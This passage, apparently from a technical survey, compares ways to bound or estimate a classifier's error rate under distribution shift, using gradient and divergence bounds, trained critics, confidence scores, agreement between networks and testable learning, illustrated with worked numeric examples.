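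Experiments by Khromov and Singh suggest that the gradient of the loss changes away from the source mostly because of the prediction error, rather than the Jacobian of the logits. On CIFAR-10, they changed training images by up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance to make six small networks fail. The largest Jacobian norm changed by at most 6% in each network, while the loss rose significantly on test images changed in the same way. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs of other small networks also had little effect on the largest Jacobian norm. The steepest slope of the logits was therefore about the same at the shifted inputs as at the original ones. The prediction error, however, can increase from almost zero to $\sqrt2$ when an image becomes misclassified, and the gradient of the loss increases with it.

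### Where the looseness comes from

The tightness ratio of the gradient bound is the product of two terms. The first is the correlation between the risk and the density ratio, and the second is the gradient factor, which compares the spread of the risk with its steepness. A constructed example shows how much each term can loosen the bound for image data.

A crude model of how pixels brighten and darken together takes the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph as jointly normal, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. The variance is 922 in the direction in which all values rise together and 0.7 in every perpendicular direction, so the Poincaré constant is 922. If a network errs on 5% of the images, with a loss of 5 and a gradient norm of 20 on each, and has negligible loss and gradient on the rest, the standard deviation of the loss is 1.09 and the root mean square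 gradient norm is 4.47. The gradient factor is $1.09/(\sqrt{922}\times4.47) = 0.008$, which makes the bound 125 times too large for any shift.

One hypothetical new camera adds 0.1 to every colour value, and another adds 0.1 to half of them and subtracts 0.1 from the other half in a fixed pattern. Both move each image by a distance of 5.54. The table lists an assumed but plausible increase in loss for each camera.

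| Shift | Chi-squared divergence | Assumed rise in loss | Looseness from the correlation | Looseness from the gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values rise together | 0.034 | 0.05 | 4 times | 125 times |
| Fixed pattern of rises and falls | $10^{19}$ | 1 | 4 billion times | 125 times |

The source images already differ a lot in overall brightness, so the first shift hardly changes their distribution. The second adds a pattern very rare in the source, so the chi-squared divergence becomes enormous whether or not the classifier responds to it.

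A real change of camera or site usually alters fine details, such as sensor noise and sharpness, as well as overall brightness. For most such shifts, the correlation is therefore probably the factor that loosens the bound most. If only the mix of familiar pictures changes, as when one season becomes more common in the data, the gradient factor probably loosens it more. The matrix form of the Poincaré inequality can reduce the gradient factor. In the example, if the gradient of the loss lies entirely in the directions with variance 0.7, the matrix form lowers the looseness from 125 to about 3.

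### How to test the full bound

None of these studies compares the full gradient and chi-squared bound with the measured change in a large classifier's risk, and such a test may not exist yet. Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with measured errors, but that certificate doesn't use gradients.

An image generator would make the test possible because every factor would be known or easy to estimate. Researchers could fix a class $y$, draw standard normal noise $Z$, generate an image $G(Z)$ of that class and classify it. They would treat the loss $\ell(f(G(Z)),y)$ as a function of the noise and shift the noise's mean by a vector $\delta$. Because the source distribution is standard normal, its Poincaré constant is exactly 1, and the chi-squared divergence is exactly $e^{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}-1$. The label stays certain because it is the class given to the generator.

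The team would use perhaps 100,000 draws to measure the variance of the loss, its mean squared gradient with respect to the noise, and the change in average loss when the same draws move by $\delta$. These three numbers give the tightness ratio and both of its factors. Repeating the measurement for several networks, classes and directions would show how much the ratio varies.

For a small shift $\delta$, the change in average loss is about $\delta\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell]$, and the bound is about $\lVert\delta\rVert$ times the root mean square gradient. If only a share $q$ of the images have non-negligible gradients, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the length of the average gradient to about $\sqrt q$ times the root mean square. The tightness ratio, which is the actual change divided by the bound, is therefore at most about $\sqrt q$, even if all these gradients point in the direction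 of the shift. The bound is then too large by a factor of at least about 4.5 for $q=5\%$ and 10 for $q=1\%$. It is looser still if the gradients point in different directions.

The test would measure the bound for generated images, which may lack the gaps between real ones. For real photographs, researchers could reweight a labelled test set by a known function of brightness. The variance of the weights would then give the chi-squared divergence. The Poincaré constant $C$ would still be unknown, so they could measure the correlation separately, but the gradient factor only multiplied by $\sqrt C$.

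## Does unlabelled data from the new distribution give better predictions?

A bound that uses only the size of a shift has to hold for the worst shift of that size. Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution show which shift has occurred, so only their labels remain unknown.

With one-dimensional inputs, unlabelled data can be enough to estimate the new error rate. Suppose the ecologist knows that darkness is normally distributed with variance 1 at both sites, and 10,000 unlabelled pictures from the new site show that the mean has increased by 0.5. She can weight the errors on 10,000 labelled pictures from the old site by the density ratio and average them. For the hard error set, this estimates the new error rate of 6.7% with a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, whereas the chi-squared bound only shows that the rate is at most 10.2%.

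Reweighting fails for whole photographs because the density ratio varies too much. When each of 3,072 coordinates moves by 0.1, 10,000 weighted pictures carry less information than one labelled picture from the new site.

If the target consists only of inputs that the source never produces, no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data is enough to estimate the classifier's risk reliably. The classifier might be right on all of those inputs or wrong on all of them. The data are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate, which is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, conclude that every method needs an assumption, and that users should be able to judge whether it is plausible.

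### The classical bound

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, assume that some classifier in a chosen set $H$ does well on both distributions. Write $\varepsilon_P(h)$ for the error rate of $h$ on the source and $\varepsilon_P(h,h')$ for the share of source inputs to which $h$ and $h'$ give different labels, and likewise for $Q$. The divergence is the largest change in disagreement over all pairs of classifiers in $H$,

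$$d_H(P,Q) = \sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\varepsilon_Q(h,h')-\varepsilon_P(h,h')\big|,$$

and the joint error is

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in H}\big[\varepsilon_P(h)+\varepsilon_Q(h)\big].$$

Then every classifier $f$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_Q(f) \le \varepsilon_P(f)+d_H(P,Q)+\lambda.$$

Ben-David and colleagues define the divergence as twice this quantity and put half of it in the bound. To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest joint error. If $f$ is wrong on a target input, then either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_Q(f)\le\varepsilon_Q(h^*)+\varepsilon_Q(f,h^*)$. The probability that they disagree is at most $d_H$ higher on the target than on the source, where it is at most $\varepsilon_P(f)+\varepsilon_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

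We can estimate $d_H$ from unlabelled inputs, but $\lambda$ depends on the target labels. If only the input distribution changes, $\lambda$ is zero when the true labelling rule belongs to $H$. A larger $H$ is more likely to contain that rule but also raises the divergence.

To apply the bound to the hard error set, suppose a picture shows an animal exactly when its darkness is above 2, and the classifier always answers "no animal". Let $H$ contain every rule that answers "animal" above some threshold, including an infinite one, so that $\lambda=0$. Two such rules disagree on the pictures between their thresholds, and the divergence is 0.197, the same as the total variation distance. The error rate is therefore bounded by 0.220, so the unlabelled pictures have not improved the bound.

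Rosenfeld and Garg say that for neural networks the bound is usually vacuous and too hard to compute. If some pair of classifiers in $H$ agrees on every source image and disagrees on every target image, the divergence is 1, however well $f$ does on the target. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested a related distance as a predictor of accuracy. They trained a classifier to tell source images from target images and converted its success rate into a distance. They used artificially corrupted images to fit a regression from this distance to the drop in accuracy. For natural shifts of ImageNet, the regression's predictions were not significantly better than assuming no drop, which was wrong by an average of 23 percentage points.

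### Training a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg bound the error of one given classifier $f$ instead of every classifier in $H$. Let $y^*$ be the true labelling rule. The exact change in the error rate is

$$\varepsilon_Q(f)-\varepsilon_P(f) = \varepsilon_Q(f,y^*)-\varepsilon_P(f,y^*).$$

They call the right-hand side the disagreement discrepancy between $f$ and $y^*$. Since $y^*$ is unknown on the target, they replace it with a second classifier $h'$, the critic, trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible. The method has four steps:

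1. Record the predictions of $f$ on source images and on unlabelled target images.
2. Train a linear critic on the network's internal features, or on its logits, to repeat the predictions of $f$ on source images and to give different labels on target images.
3. On fresh images, measure how often the critic disagrees with $f$ on the target, and subtract how often it disagrees on the source.
4. Add this difference $\hat\Delta(f,h')$ to the measured source error rate $\hat\varepsilon_P(f)$, along with a margin for sampling error.

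With $n_P$ source images, $n_Q$ target images and a failure probability $\delta$, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_Q(f) \le \hat\varepsilon_P(f)+\hat\Delta(f,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Pn_Q}}.$$

The margin at 99% confidence is 0.048 with 5,000 images from each distribution, and at least 0.18 with only 68 target images, as in some of their tests.

A poorly trained critic makes the bound too low, so the choice of training loss matters. On the target, Rosenfeld and Garg penalise the critic when its score for the label chosen by $f$ is high relative to its average score for the other labels. This loss gave an average discrepancy of 0.33 on fresh images, compared with 0.17 for an earlier method that maximised the cross-entropy.

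The bound relies on one assumption, that the discrepancy between $f$ and the true labelling rule is no larger than the discrepancy between $f$ and the critic. This is plausible because the critic is trained to make its discrepancy with $f$ large, while the true labels were not chosen to make $f$ fail. The assumption is certain to hold if the true rule is one of the possible critics and training finds the critic with the largest discrepancy.

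In the example with animals in dark pictures, the best critic has a threshold of 0.25. Its discrepancy is 0.197, so the assumption holds, but the bound is no better than the classical one. This critic disagrees with the classifier on 40% of the old pictures, although the ecologist knows that the classifier is wrong on only 2.3% of them. If she allowed only critics that disagree with the classifier on 2.3% of the old pictures, the threshold would have to be 2 and the bound would be exact.

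If the new site is brighter instead, every critic disagrees with the classifier less often there, so the bound allows no increase in the error rate. The classical bound allows an increase of 0.197 because it does not depend on the sign of the change.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 collections of images, including satellite photographs and tissue scans. With a critic trained on the logits, the bound was at or above the true error rate in 98.9% of cases, close to the 99% confidence level. On average it was 15 percentage points from the true error rate, nearly always above it. With a critic trained on all the features, the bound was never below the true error rate, but it was 28 points too high on average. It stayed below 100% even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 points.

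They then used the target labels to check the assumption directly. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, they could establish it with near certainty in 56% of cases for critics trained on all the features and in 26% for critics trained on the logits. In the remaining cases, they could not tell from the data whether it held.

The bound is less reliable for networks trained to make the features of source and target images indistinguishable. Suppose we guess that an image is "target" whenever a critic disagrees with $f$, and "source" otherwise. With equal numbers of source and target images, this guess is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ is the critic's discrepancy. Such training therefore keeps every critic's discrepancy small, even if $f$ makes many errors on the target images. For these networks, the bound from the logits held in only 75% of cases.

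### Estimates from confidence

Other methods predict the target error rate without bounding it. Many use a network's confidence, the largest of its softmax probabilities. If the confidence at each input were $1-r(x)$, its average over the target distribution would equal the target accuracy under any input shift.

The usual definition of a calibrated network requires only that, among inputs that receive the same confidence, the share of correct predictions equals that confidence. In the running example, a classifier that is 97.7% confident on every picture is calibrated at the old site, where its error rate is 2.3%. At the new site, its average confidence still implies an error rate of 2.3%, but the true rate is 6.7%.

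Guillory and colleagues correct for constant overconfidence by subtracting the fall in average confidence, which they call the difference of confidences, from the source accuracy. On natural shifts of ImageNet, average confidence was off from the true accuracy by 9.2 points on average, and the corrected estimate was off by 7.2. A regression fitted on corrupted images reduced this to 5.0. For ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected to make ImageNet classifiers fail, the average prediction error was 39 points.

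Average thresholded confidence (Garg and colleagues, 2022) chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source pictures below it equals the source error rate, then uses the share of target pictures below it as the predicted target error rate. If confidence falls as pictures get darker, the threshold for the hard error set corresponds to a darkness of 2, and the prediction is exact. For the smoother classifier with $s=1$, the threshold corresponds to a darkness of 1.41. The method then predicts an error rate of 18.0% after the move to the right, when the true rate is 14.4%, and 2.8% after a move to the left, when the true rate is 3.9%. It exaggerates the change in both directions because it counts every picture past the threshold as an error and every other picture as correct.

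Rosenfeld and Garg compared these estimates with their own bound. The table leaves out the networks trained to hide the difference between source and target. Another method, confidence optimal transport, uses a transport distance between the source labels and the predicted probabilities on the target.

| Method | Average error, in points | Predicted error rate high enough | Average shortfall otherwise, in points |
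|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% of shifts | 11.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.6 | 17% | 12.4 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 29% | 8.2 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7.0 | 26% | 8.6 |
| Critic on logits | 14.9 | 99% | 0.1 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling margin | 8.9 | 76% | 7.7 |

The four confidence methods each predicted an error rate at least as high as the true one for at most 29% of the shifts, whereas an estimator that erred equally often in both directions would do so for about half. They underestimated the error rate most where the true accuracy was lowest.

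Adding a safety margin helps only partly. Rosenfeld and Garg added a constant to the error rates predicted by average thresholded confidence, choosing it on other data sets so that 95% of predictions would be at least as high as the true error rate. The average gap between predicted and true error rates rose to 15.0 points, about the same as the critic's, and 94% of predictions were high enough. The rest were too low by 8.8 points on average.

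### Agreement between networks

We can also measure how often two networks give the same label without knowing the true labels. Miller and colleagues found that, for many shifts, if we apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to the source and target accuracies of different networks and plot one against the other, the points lie close to a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when this happens, the source and target agreement rates of pairs of networks, plotted the same way, lie close to nearly the same line.

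Their simplest method measures the agreement of every pair of networks on source and target images, fits the line, and uses it to convert a network's source accuracy into a target accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205. For a network with 95% source accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)=1.645$, so the predicted target accuracy is $\Phi(0.857\times1.645-0.205)$, or 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%. A refined method also uses the network's agreement with other networks on the target images.

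On eight shifts where the straight line held, the refined method had average errors between 0.3 and 3.9 points. Average thresholded confidence was nearly as good on most of these and slightly better on two. The difference was larger on two shifts where the line did not hold. For tumour detection at new hospitals, the refined method had an average error of 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for average thresholded confidence. For species recognition at new camera traps, the errors were 5.0 and 12.1 respectively. Plain average confidence did best on the camera traps, with an error of 4.5.

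The ecologist can check without labels whether agreement follows a straight line. In the six main examples where the method worked, a line explained at least 97% of the variation in agreement. For the camera traps it explained 42%, so she would have reason not to trust the prediction. This check relies on a pattern observed in neural networks, not on a theorem. For random forests and other kinds of classifier, the accuracy and agreement lines differ.

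The method needs at least three networks, but they can be snapshots from a single training run. With snapshots, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a new version of the ImageNet test set.

### Gradients with respect to the weights

The gradient bounds use the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, whereas Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, use the derivative with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. They label each target image with the network's prediction if the network's confidence is above 0.5, and with a random label otherwise. They then average the gradients of the cross-entropy loss over all the images and take the norm of the average. A large norm suggests low accuracy.

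For one image, this gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the image's features. If the network is confidently wrong, the method uses its wrong prediction as the label, so the prediction error is close to zero and the image contributes almost nothing. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that the network makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low. Their theorem bounds how much the target loss changes when the weights change, but not the target loss itself.

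The score is not an error rate, so the evaluation measures how well a straight line relates it to accuracy. The line explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, averaged over three networks. On Office-31, a set of pictures of office objects from three sources, it explained 61%.

To turn such a score into an accuracy, we need labelled examples of shifted data. *Leveraging Gradient Information for Out-of-Domain Performance Estimations* (Khramtsova, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) makes these by altering the colour, contrast and other properties of labelled source images. It then fits a regression on the altered images that predicts accuracy from the sizes of the loss's first and second derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights. The loss is the entropy of the network's predictions, so there is no need to guess labels. The table gives average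 errors in percentage points.

| Method | Digits | ImageNetV2 | Three WILDS data sets | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 9.1 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7.8 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| First and second derivatives | 4.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Among these four methods, the derivative method had the lowest average error on every benchmark, but not for every shift. For the camera traps in WILDS, its accuracy estimate was off by 3.6 points, compared with 1.4 for the difference of confidences and 14.8 for confidence optimal transport. On quick drawings from DomainNet, where the true accuracy was 12.6%, the derivative method was off by 9.1 points and confidence optimal transport by 51.8. Another method, which counts a prediction as correct if its entropy is below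 a fixed threshold, did better on PACS, with an average error of 2.2 points, but its average error on the digits was 32.7. The tables do not include average thresholded confidence or agreement between networks.

The same experiments show that a score can correlate strongly with accuracy on artificial shifts and still predict it badly on another shift. One score measures how far a network's weights move when it trains on its own predictions for the target. It followed accuracy closely on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but its prediction on CIFAR-10.1 was wrong by 26.7 points. All the average errors in this section are for images, although Baek and colleagues also looked for their pattern in language models that answer questions about a text.

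### Algorithms that may decline

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that can refuse to give an answer. The algorithm receives labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, then either rejects or returns a classifier. If the true rule belongs to a chosen set $H$, the algorithm must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

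- If it returns a classifier, that classifier has a target error rate of at most $\epsilon$.
- If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it returns a classifier.

The first condition must hold for every possible target distribution. The second prevents an algorithm from meeting the first by always rejecting, but the algorithm may still reject harmless shifts.

One of their methods looks for inputs whose labels the source data leave uncertain. Suppose the ecologist knows that pictures show an animal exactly when their darkness exceeds some threshold, and wants to learn that threshold from 10,000 labelled pictures. If the true threshold is 2, the lightest picture with an animal and the darkest one without will typically differ in darkness by about 0.004. Only pictures in that gap have uncertain labels. After the distribution moves right by 0.5, about 0.05% of new pictures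 fall there, so she can accept any threshold inside the gap. She would have to reject if many new pictures fell in the gap.

When inputs have many dimensions, the set of uncertain inputs can be too large for this method. A second method compares the averages of all products of up to $k$ input coordinates under the two distributions, and rejects if any differ too much. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the source labels and uses its sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when enough of these averages match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. The proof requires two polynomials, one above the true rule and one below it, that are close together on the source.

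Klivans and colleagues prove that efficient algorithms exist for the following classifiers, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates and "half-space" means a linear classifier.

| Classifiers | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces whose plane passes through the origin | Log-concave, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction | Polynomial in $d/\epsilon$ |
| All half-spaces, with error-free labels | Standard normal | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
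| Intersections of $\ell$ half-spaces | Standard normal, or independent fair coin flips | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Independent fair coin flips | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |

They also cover logical formulas of limited depth. For some other classes, such as convex sets under a normal distribution, they prove that every such algorithm needs time exponential in $d$, although learning without a shift is much faster.

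If no rule in $H$ fits both distributions perfectly, the guarantee becomes a constant multiple of the joint error $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. Their advantage over the classical bound is in computation, because every known method for computing the classical bound's divergence takes exponential time, even for half-spaces. Their own methods are still too slow for photographs. For a photograph with 3,072 colour values and $k=4$, the second method would have to compare about 4 trillion averages.

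*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers rather than class labels. The error is the root mean squared difference between the predicted and true numbers. If the algorithm accepts, the target error is at most the best source error of any network in the class, plus $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$. The theorem requires source inputs with light tails and some limit on the size of the numbers being predicted, but it requires no assumption about the target inputs.

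For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the source inputs are bounded and their moments satisfy a further condition. For more general networks, the running time can grow exponentially in $1/\epsilon$. The algorithm fits its own function by a form of polynomial regression, and the guarantee applies only to that function, not to a network that the ecologist already uses.
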